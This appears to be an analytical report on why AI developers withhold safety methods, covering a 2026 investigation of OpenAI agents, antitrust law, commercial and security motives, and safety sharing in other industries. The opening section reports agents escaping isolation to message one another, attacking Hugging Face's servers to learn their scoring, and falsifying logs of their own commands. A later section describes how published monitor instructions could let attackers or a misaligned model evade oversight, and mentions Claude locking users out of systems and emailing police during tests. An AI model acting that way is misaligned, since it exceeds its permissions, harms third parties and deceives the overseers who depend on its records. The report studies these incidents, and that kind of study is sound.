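In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's servers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. About 1,200 of them, which should have been isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test would score them. OpenAI invited two METR researchers, and one from Redwood Research who was working for METR, to investigate on its premises.

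Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe access that no questionnaire could provide. Over six days they examined about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

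The access let the investigators discover that their evidence was incomplete. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, but found only three of those agents in the roughly 285 transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts held about 30 percent of the relevant activity, and invited the investigators back to study a fuller set. In that set, they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author or script. Any company investigating an incident could use this check on its own records.

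The methods appendix outlines the rest fairly well. The investigators had a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records. For each relevant passage, the model explained what was happening and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An early search for deception missed agents that had falsified the recorded output of their own commands. After the investigators noticed some examples, they added a search for tampering, and follow-up work found at least 96 cases. Other developers can learn from this that a general search for deception can miss a specific and serious form of it, and that a transcript may not be a true record of what an agent did.

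The investigators did not publish their prompts or code. Cotra cites this as an example of how limited capacity and redactions keep an investigation from being fully transparent. The prompts would have been useful because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues got somewhat better results by adjusting their prompts, but another developer would have to work out those adjustments for itself.

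OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some numbers and parts of the methods appendix.

The agreed scope left the largest gap for an engineer interested in alignment training. METR had earlier proposed that an investigation of this kind should ask how the misbehaviour arose in training and how a company could correct it. The agreement with OpenAI excluded that question and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they obeyed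 one another so readily, but following this up was out of scope. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the model behind about 95 percent of the agents.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the investigators could not run experiments on the main model and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. Both points are fair, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out deception by GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI said that it had deactivated the main model and that its own researchers could not use it either, and nobody could have read so many long transcripts by hand in six days. Cotra thinks that a careful reader can now interpret the incident about as well as she can. That is plausible for what the agents did and how they reasoned, but much less plausible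 for why OpenAI's training produced agents that behaved this way, which a competitor would need to know to avoid the same result.

Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

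About five weeks after the investigators published, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact for the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it fired him because of the way he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety oversight bodies, argues that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies while the work went on. The letter maintains that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies in place at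 the time.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

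The other two cases differ from Korbak's. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting, she had asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Korbak and colleagues write that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and that he understood senior people at OpenAI to support the work.

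The public evidence does not show who is right. Korbak's account rests on a conversation that OpenAI has not described. Even if his account is accurate, the complaint about how he communicated could mean that he shared something he should not have, or that the company had come to dislike such close contact. OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss former employees publicly, but without specifics, outsiders cannot check its claim that the policies were clear.

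If OpenAI is right, enforcing the rules may help outside evaluators in the long run, because a company that cannot trust its staff to respect the agreed limits will let fewer outsiders in. If Korbak is right, employees have reason to avoid informal conversations like those in which Wijk and colleagues learned how OpenAI had assembled the data and that it had trained agents to collaborate. Employees who cannot tell which account is true may become more cautious anyway and send evaluators' questions to the lawyers.

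Balesni's dismissal also affects contact between competitors more directly. His work, which depended on explaining OpenAI's position to people at other companies, is one of the few known examples of safety researchers at competing developers working on a shared technical problem.

Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organizations. They also want it to keep chief executive Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. With that access, an evaluator could ask the open-ended questions about training that METR had to leave out of its questionnaire. Engineers at other companies would benefit only if OpenAI then let the evaluator publish the answers.

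## Why companies withhold detail: law, competition and security

An AI company that declines to explain a safety method may be worried about antitrust law, competitors, attackers or lawsuits. Each worry applies to different details, so outsiders can compare these worries with what companies leave out of their documents. Antitrust law received the most public attention in 2026.

### How antitrust law treats a shared method

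Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

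Suppose one company gives another its monitor's instructions, alarm threshold and false-alarm rate. The companies have not agreed on a price or promised to sell less, so a court would very probably apply the rule of reason. The recipient gets a better monitor sooner, without repeating the first company's experiments, and the two still compete for customers. A plaintiff would have to argue that the engineers also exchanged release dates or prices, or that the companies stopped competing on safety once they used the same monitor.

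A training recipe is a harder case, because companies compete partly on their data mixes and graders. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists the sharing of competitively sensitive information among the antitrust concerns about safety collaborations. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, proposes a narrower test, quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group. He would deny protection to exchanges of sensitive information that the collaboration does not need. A joint project on alignment training would almost certainly need the grader's instructions, but it would not need the companies' sales forecasts.

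Competitors can also conduct joint research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not the usual triple damages. Felstead notes that the law covers the exchange of research information and that well-drafted safety projects could qualify.

Publishing safety practices carries far less antitrust risk than discussing them with competitors, because an illegal agreement needs at least two parties. A company that decides on its own to print its grader's instructions in a system card has not made an agreement with anyone. Antitrust law may therefore discourage engineers at competing companies from talking to each other, but it is a poor explanation for what system cards leave out.

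### Agreements to slow development

The legal risk is much greater if companies agree to delay or pause development. A court could see this as an agreement to restrict output, which Felstead describes as a classic restraint that the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) warns that a coordinated limit on releases could be illegal per se, and that safety is a weak defense even under the rule of reason.

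The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. A professional association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Companies that share a monitor do not need such a defense, because they can argue that sharing improves their products and avoids duplicate research, which are benefits that courts already recognize.

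Most of the 2026 debate was about slowing down. Lawfare reported that Anthropic had written that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that leading companies want to protect their position from newcomers. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that request safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, called the request "a ruse".

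Even if these critics are right about a slowdown, that does not show anything wrong with explaining a monitor to a competitor. The companies' positions also differ. OpenAI has said it needs no waiver, which makes it harder for OpenAI to blame antitrust law for its silence about methods.

### The law at the end of 2026

From 2000 to 2024, companies could consult Justice Department and FTC guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These described "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, partly because they did not address technologies such as AI, and offered no replacement. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he does not necessarily oppose guidance, despite his suspicion of the companies.

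In February 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines. Several groups, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute, asked for a safe harbor for work on AI safety and security. The institute noted that a 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information is still in effect, but mainly covers technical items such as internet addresses and the signatures of known threats. According to Just Security, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by August.

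Members of Congress tried to write an antitrust exemption into law. In June, Rep. Bob Latta offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would have added one to the annual defense bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. As of early December, there was no public record that it had become law. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a separate bill on July 23, and AIP's tracker entry, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no later action.

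Under the separate U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without notifying anyone. They could also agree to delay or limit development, but only after sending the Justice Department a written description of the risk and the proposed restriction.

The covered risks include AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down, so the design of a monitor for misaligned agents should qualify. Because "assistance" includes personnel, a company could lend a competitor an engineer for a week to pass on know-how that nobody has written down.

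Training methods would qualify less easily. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk, with at most an "insubstantial part" of the activity serving another purpose. Recipients would also need internal controls to limit other uses. Companies could meet these conditions fairly easily when sharing a monitor that only reads transcripts, but would have difficulty when sharing a data mix that makes a model both safer and more popular with customers.

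The protection for information sharing also excludes price and cost information. An engineer deciding whether to copy a monitor will want to know what it costs to run, but a cautious lawyer might forbid asking. The companies could perhaps share how much computing time it uses instead, though anyone in the industry can convert that into dollars.

Latta's amendment used nearly the same wording but offered less certainty. A company would lose its protection if the Justice Department or the FTC determined that it was not acting in good faith. So a lawyer could not be sure in advance that an exchange was safe, even though the exemption is mainly meant to provide greater certainty.

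### Guidance or an exemption

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors need special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law.

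The panel answered a question about slowing down, so the result is little direct evidence about sharing methods. Experts who think existing law can handle a coordinated slowdown would presumably think it can handle a shared monitor more easily. The Chamber did not name the respondents or publish a full count of their answers.

Supporters of legislation reply that guidance would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Just Security cites cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of threat information, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an explicit exemption in 2015. The exemption may have changed little about what was legal, but it made clear that companies could share this information. Just Security's contributors are advocates as well as analysts, since they had drafted an earlier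 proposal and advised the sponsors of the new bill.

### Whether the legal risk is real

Legal uncertainty seems to be a greater danger to companies that exchange safety methods than any likely judgment against them. Felstead and Just Security cite no case in which an agency or private plaintiff sued AI developers over such an exchange. Just Security accepts that existing law presumably permits some sharing of information about AI security risks. Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange information about jailbreaks and threats.

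But fear of antitrust law can stop companies from sharing information that a court would let them share. Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, testified about distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. US companies say that Chinese developers have done this on a large scale through deceptive accounts. All the Forum's members want to stop it, but Meserole said antitrust concerns had made them cautious even about discussing how to identify it, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". This is the best evidence that antitrust law discourages cooperation, because the companies held back despite a strong commercial reason to work together.

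Antitrust law probably affects ordinary engineers too. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often mention their lawyers' antitrust concerns in off-the-record discussions. Legal review takes time, and a busy researcher may not ask for it.

Other evidence is weaker than it first appears. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only publicly released models in 2025 because access to unreleased ones would have attracted regulators' attention. The International Center for Law & Economics repeats this suggestion, so the two sources offer a single conjecture. The Center also argues that most of the harm comes from collaborations that companies never attempt. That is plausible, but nobody can count these collaborations, and a company that does not want to help a competitor can always give legal risk as its reason.

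Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion, but Just Security stresses that an answer often takes months, which is too slow during an attack. A project to compare training recipes could wait that long, and ProMarket notes that asking the regulators would help ensure that a collaboration stays good for competition. If companies badly wanted to exchange alignment methods, they could have submitted a detailed proposal and learned whether the regulators would object.

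### Who pays for disclosure and who benefits

Companies also have a commercial reason to say little. Suppose a company has developed a better way to stop models from cheating in training and is deciding whether to publish full instructions.

| Effect of publishing | The company | Its competitors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time to write and check the instructions | −$1 million | | |
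| Customers who switch to competitors | −$3 million | +$3 million | |
| Experiments that competitors need not repeat | | +$4 million | |
| Fewer accidents | | | +$5 million |
| Total | −$4 million | +$7 million | +$5 million |

Publishing the instructions would make society as a whole $8 million better off, but the company would lose $4 million, so it keeps them to itself. Every company faces the same choice, and each would benefit from its competitors' disclosures whether or not it published anything itself.

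An opposing argument is that companies have a selfish reason to help their competitors avoid disasters. A serious accident at one developer could frighten every developer's customers and lead to restrictions on the whole industry. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for instance, Just Security argued that companies might reasonably want the government to evaluate models earlier in development. Such evaluations would also affect developers that had no part in the attack.

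Suppose a competitor's accident would cost the company $500 million. If publishing the method lowered the chance of that accident by one percentage point, the company would save $5 million on average, more than the $4 million cost of publishing. It would break even at a reduction of 0.8 percentage points. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the company expects competitors to use the method and the method to work for them.

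People who rebuild published methods have found that a missing detail as small as the treatment of padding tokens can spoil a result. A company that publishes most of a method may therefore give away commercially useful ideas while doing little to prevent an accident, which gives it some reason to publish either everything or almost nothing. Warnings are an exception, because they can be useful without the full method and sharing them does the company little harm.

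A company also loses more by revealing how it makes models reliable in daily work than by revealing how it watches its own agents for sabotage. Customers will pay for a coding model that does not delete failing tests, but they have little reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of a global catastrophe, because that benefit goes to everyone, including people who bought from a competitor.

Commercial rivalry better explains the gaps in Anthropic's September card about training than those about monitoring. The company withholds its data mix and grader instructions, which have obvious commercial value, but it also leaves out the instructions for its internal monitor, which it does not need in order to sell Claude.

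### Trade secrets

Trade secret law strengthens the commercial motive for secrecy. In the United States, a company can sue someone who takes valuable information that it has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, but it permanently loses this protection for anything it publishes. A lawyer who is unsure how valuable a data mix is will therefore advise waiting, since the company can still publish it later.

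A private exchange is different because a confidentiality agreement can preserve the secret, but a breach is hard to prove. If a competitor's next model improves, the company that shared the recipe may not be able to tell whether the competitor misused it or found the same improvement independently. The U.S. Senate bill would not solve this problem because its exemption covers only antitrust law.

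A secret also loses value over time. Competitors develop similar methods, and employees who change jobs take their general experience with them, even if they take no documents. Commercial secrecy is therefore a much better reason to withhold the recipe for a new model than for a retired one.

### Claims that companies hoard safety research

Some critics accuse companies of withholding important safety findings for commercial advantage. The evidence is mainly reports from current and former employees.

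In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. In July 2025 Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that the number of approvals was growing and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

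One Anthropic researcher said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another later said that researchers were generally free to publish but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of preparing it.

These accounts show that companies control publication and sometimes consider their commercial interests, but they don't show how much safety research the companies suppress. The sources are few and mostly anonymous, some left their employers before speaking, and the Google embargo covers much more than safety research. No source identifies a finished, working safety method that competitors lacked and a company withheld to stay ahead. Companies have also published research that helped their competitors, including Constitutional AI and OpenAI's warning that models can learn to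 hide their intentions from a monitor.

A company's internal records would provide better evidence if they showed how many safety studies its researchers completed, how many it published within a year, and why it held back the others. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether a result was suppressed or nobody had time to write it up.

Lack of time probably explains much of the missing detail. A method may depend on a dozen internal tools, and a researcher who wants outsiders to use it has to remove those dependencies, repeat the experiments and get approval. That takes weeks the researcher could spend on the next model, and many results are small improvements that would make an unimpressive paper. Lack of time is a reasonable explanation for missing ablations, which require new experiments, but a weak one for a missing mixing ratio, which the company already has in a configuration file.

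Researchers also worry about contaminating training data. Developers train models on text from the public web, so a published transcript of a model deceiving its testers may end up in the next model's training data. That model could then learn what a test looks like or what a monitor looks for. Developers can try to filter such material out, but copies and summaries make this difficult. The concern applies to transcripts, test questions and monitor instructions, but has little bearing on details such as how much computing power a method needs or what share of a training mix is coding tasks.

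### Methods that also make models more capable

A company that cared only about safety would still have reasons to keep some details private. The most serious reason applies to methods that improve both a model's behaviour and its abilities.

RLHF is the standard example. Researchers developed it partly to align models with what people want, but it also turned pretrained models into useful assistants, which brought in customers and money for more powerful models. Research on supervising models whose work is too difficult for people to check may have the same effect, because a grader that can recognize a correct answer to a very hard problem can also train a model to produce one.

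A published recipe is available to every developer, including those that take few precautions. Meserole testified that US models once led foreign models by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped reduce the lead to between four and six months. If a published recipe shortened it further, the leading companies would have less time to test dangerous capabilities before others could reproduce them. Developers that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could then spread those capabilities where no company could monitor their use.

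This is a strong argument for withholding complete training recipes: the data mix, the order of the stages, the computing budget, and graders that improve general problem-solving. It is a much weaker argument for withholding data that teaches a model when to refuse. The safety examples that Wang and colleagues used made models slightly worse at reasoning, so a competitor could hardly have used them to build a more powerful system. The argument also gives little reason to withhold an account of a faulty environment or the false-alarm rate of a monitor.

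Just Security notes that a developer who distills another company's model can copy its capabilities without reliably copying the safeguards trained into it. That developer already has much of what secrecy was supposed to protect, but lacks safeguards that published safety methods could supply. Publishing those methods would help only if the developer wanted to use them. Even then, the benefit would be limited if the developer released the model's weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the model's refusals with cheap further training.

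### Details that help attackers and spoil tests

A monitor's exact instructions can help someone evade it. Suppose a company uses a second model to check conversations for signs of misuse, and an attacker wants the main model's help with a cyberattack. An attacker who doesn't have the monitor's instructions has to experiment on the company's own service, where each failure may get the account blocked. If the company publishes the instructions, the alarm threshold and the name of the monitoring model, the attacker can build a copy, try thousands of phrasings in private, and then use only one that passes.

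A misaligned model that encountered the same information in training or in the company's files could also use it. This is a practical concern, because David Rein found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitors when he tested them. Publishing such a weakness before fixing it would be reckless.

The danger lies in publishing current instructions, exact thresholds and unrepaired gaps in coverage. Companies have less reason to withhold the share of activity they monitor, the proportion of planted attacks that reach a human reviewer, or the time a reviewer takes to respond. An attacker who learns that a company misses 20 percent of activity still does not know which 20 percent. Companies can also describe a weakness after they have repaired it, as METR did with Rein's findings. The general design of a monitor falls in between, since publishing it might help an attacker a little and another developer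 a great deal.

Publishing a test can also make it less useful, because a good score means little once a model has trained on the questions. A developer can do this by accident when it collects training data from the web. The company that wrote the test then has to write a new one, and can no longer compare new models with old ones.

The risk of spoiling a test is a sound reason to withhold the questions, the judge's exact prompt and any planted attacks that are still in use. A company can still explain how it wrote the test, how often the judge agrees with people, and what the model did wrong. It could also publish the questions once it has replaced the test. The argument does not apply to most of the training recipe, since another developer cannot spoil Anthropic's tests by learning how much coding data Anthropic used.

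The risks of helping attackers and spoiling tests are also stronger reasons to avoid publishing details than to avoid sharing them privately. A company could give a monitor's instructions to a competitor's safety team under strict controls without making them available to criminals or to companies that collect text from the web. Every additional recipient increases the chance of a leak, but the companies already accept that risk when they exchange jailbreaks. Private exchange does less to address the concern that details could speed up capability development, because the competitor may be the developer that a company least wants to accelerate.

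### Candour and legal liability

A frank safety report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. In a negligence case, an injured person may have to show that the developer knew, or should have known, about a danger. Suppose an agent guesses a customer's password and deletes their records. A system card stating that the model had learned to guess passwords in training would help the customer's lawyer show that the developer knew about the danger. Investigators could use the same passage to decide which internal documents to demand.

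A company that publishes less gives opponents in a lawsuit less to start from, though a court can still order it to hand over internal records. The legal risk of publishing is therefore greatest for problems that outsiders would not otherwise have known to ask about. Lawyers may also discourage researchers from writing down tentative worries, which would make internal discussions worse as well as public reports. Disclosure laws can make it harder for a company to stay silent, but the company still has an incentive to use vague wording.

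Candour can also bring bad press. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that when testers gave Claude access to a computer and told it to take initiative, it sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police about apparent wrongdoing. Anthropic described this as concerning behaviour in unusual conditions. Some readers and news reports still treated it as peculiar to Claude, or even as something Anthropic had intended, although a company that never ran the test would have had nothing to report.

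Fear of lawsuits gives a company reason to withhold failures, known weaknesses and predictions of harm, but little reason to hide grader instructions that work, the order of its training stages or the results of an ablation. Outsiders cannot see the failures that a company's lawyers removed, so liability may keep more out of these documents than they can tell. But Anthropic's September card describes faulty training environments openly and the data mix only vaguely, whereas a company worried mainly about lawsuits would be vaguest about what went wrong.

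## What other sciences and industries show

A company that set aside these worries and published everything on file would still leave out practical know-how that its engineers have never written down. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge, and some of it may be impossible to put into words.

### A laser that nobody built from a paper

The classic study of tacit knowledge, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), traced how physicists at seven British laboratories learned to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in 1970 and then published articles about it. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

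Collins interviewed people at all seven laboratories and found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that learned to build one had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. In four of the 12 main transfers of information that Collins mapped, someone had gone to work or study at another laboratory.

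In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains what people missed when they tried to build a laser from articles. A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not how long the lead between them should be. Builders naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. Those who had visited a successful laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built one too.

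More contact between laboratories would also have prevented wasted effort. One laboratory gave up on making a set of electrodes because its staff thought the machining had to be very precise. Another British laboratory had filed them roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

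Even after visits, attempts to build the laser often failed at first, because the builders did not fully understand why their own lasers worked. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

The physicists left out some of the detail deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Others answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. It is therefore unclear from the study which details the physicists could not write down and which they chose to withhold. The length of an electrical lead is easy to describe once somebody knows that it matters, and a later article included scale drawings and part numbers. A laboratory that set out to follow that article still began by phoning the people who wrote it to check the tolerances.

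Collins also thought this field was unusually likely to reveal tacit knowledge because it was new and experimental. A second case suggests the problem can last much longer. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Western scientists did not manage to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire until 1999, about 20 years after the originals, and he attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

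### Code and judgement

AI developers have an advantage over the physicists because they can copy code exactly. If the original program handles padding tokens correctly, so does every copy. A company that releases its code therefore passes on many details that a physicist would have had to see in the laboratory.

But the code does not record how its engineers decide which data to trust or when to stop a training run. If a model's reward suddenly rises faster than usual, an experienced engineer may suspect that the model has found a fault in an environment, read some transcripts and stop the run. A newcomer with the same code may take the rise for progress. The experienced engineer could write down "check the transcripts when the reward jumps", but would find it harder to explain how big a jump is suspicious or why a particular transcript looked wrong. Some of this judgement may become easier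 to share as AI agents run more of the experiments, because they leave a record of what they tried.

People who tried to learn how to build the laser from someone who had never built one failed, which suggests a limit on what outside evaluators can teach. METR can report that a monitor should cover an agent's notes, and any developer can act on that. But METR does not train frontier models, so it is badly placed to teach one company how another trains them.

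Competition also discouraged contact between the British laboratories. When Collins told them who else was working on the laser, they made no new contacts. The one British laboratory that helped the others freely was the most advanced and had the least to fear from them. No leading AI developer is far enough ahead to help its competitors as freely. But competitors in several other industries share safety information under rules that make sharing less risky.

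### Nuclear power plants that inspect one another

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety at all their plants. INPO describes its work in a chapter of *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, published in May 2026. INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. For a full review, it sends 18 to 25 experts, whose work includes watching the operating crews handle simulated emergencies. The utility's chief executive hears the results in person.

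The utility receives the report, but other members do not see its plant-specific details. A utility's head office can still compare its performance data with the whole industry's, according to an INPO executive interviewed in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Chief executives must also attend a meeting about the evaluations, and Claims Journal (2010) says that their involvement and the harsh but private reviews make INPO work. The industry's mutual insurer also receives the reports, and the results affect what utilities pay for insurance.

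Confidentiality protects the plants that speak frankly. Members must not pass INPO's reports to outsiders, and INPO expects them not to use the information for competitive advantage and to keep it out of lawsuits. The GAO, which audits for Congress, once found that the regulator did not routinely use INPO's evaluation reports. But if INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility has not reported it, INPO makes sure the regulator finds out.

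INPO shares methods as well as incidents. Its "Good Practices" documents give members examples of effective ways to run parts of a plant. If a plant struggles with a maintenance task, INPO can send someone from another plant that does it especially well. Utilities also lend INPO employees for 18 to 24 months, and loaned and liaison staff make up about a third of its technical workforce. INPO expected another 650 people from the industry to help with short assignments in 2025. In effect, the utilities pay for the personal contact that the physicists Collins studied had to arrange for themselves. INPO's annual budget is about $110 million.

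It is hard to tell how much safer this has made the plants. INPO reports that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows, and that the median plant is available to produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output. But INPO is describing its own success, and every US operator is in the system, so there is no outside group to compare with. NEI, the industry's trade body, also credits the regulator and the utilities' own safety culture in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT modelling study that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. This evidence is more direct, but it depends on the model's assumptions.

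### Airlines that pool flight data

US airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration run a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. Airlines voluntarily contribute data from flight recorders and safety reports from their crews. Analysts remove the details that identify an airline or a pilot, combine the data and look for patterns. Each airline can then compare its own record with the combined figures.

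Pooling data across airlines reveals problems that one airline could easily misread. An airline may blame its pilots if a few of its crews descend too steeply towards a certain airport, but if crews from every airline do the same, the approach procedure is probably at fault.

Anonymity protects airlines from embarrassment, and the programme's rules keep the FAA from using the data to punish them. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) also points to standard formats and clear governance as strengths of aviation's reporting systems. The airlines mainly share events rather than methods for preventing them. Industry and government experts later study patterns in those events and recommend changes in training, equipment or procedure. An AI equivalent would collect cases of misbehaviour from several developers and tell all of them which kinds were common, but somebody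 would still have to work out how to prevent them.

Flying has become much safer. In 1972, the worst year, 72 civil aviation crashes killed around 3,200 people, while a typical year in the past decade had 14 or 15 crashes and about 400 deaths. Data pooling can explain only a small part of this improvement. The US data-pooling programme began in 2007, after most of the improvement had happened, and aircraft, training and air traffic control had also improved.

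### Companies that warn one another of cyberattacks

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share threat indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the government. Threat indicators are signs of an attack, such as the internet address it came from, and defensive measures are ways to detect or block one, such as a rule for identifying a malicious file. Companies must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The law protects companies that do this from lawsuits over the sharing, exempts the exchange from antitrust law and limits how regulators can use the information.

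Defensive measures in cybersecurity are methods, but very small ones, such as a rule that recognises a malicious file. That rule works for any company that might receive the file, because the file is the same everywhere. The instructions for an AI monitor depend much more on the models it watches, as OpenAI found when some of its tests worked poorly on Claude. Security professionals also tend to publish general advice but share the details of carrying it out only with direct contacts or in closed groups.

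Legal protection did not guarantee that companies would share. The Department of Homeland Security set up an automated system to distribute threat indicators, but its inspector general later found that participation and the number of indicators fell sharply between 2020 and 2022. Much of the useful exchange happens in private groups, where outsiders cannot measure it. AI developers may likewise need an incentive to share, even if they obtain an antitrust exemption.

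### Self-driving car companies that keep crash data to themselves

Companies developing self-driving cars share very little with each other. In 2023, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed 12 people at 12 organizations working on these cars. Records of crashes and near-crashes help engineers make the cars safer, and the interviewees agreed that sharing these records would be useful. One complained that the many test cars around San Francisco "just collect the same data over and over".

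The interviewees worried more about what sharing the data would reveal about their companies than about privacy, since most of the companies already blurred people's faces. For example, one team looked for people lying on the ground, because this often meant that a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist. A competitor that saw the team's labelled data could learn this way of finding crashes. The data could also expose unreleased sensors and the situations in which the cars fail, and raise questions about who is legally responsible.

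Several interviewees said that working out what makes a situation dangerous often takes more effort than designing a solution, and one called data "the new gold." A company that shares its crash records would therefore give away the results of some of its hardest work.

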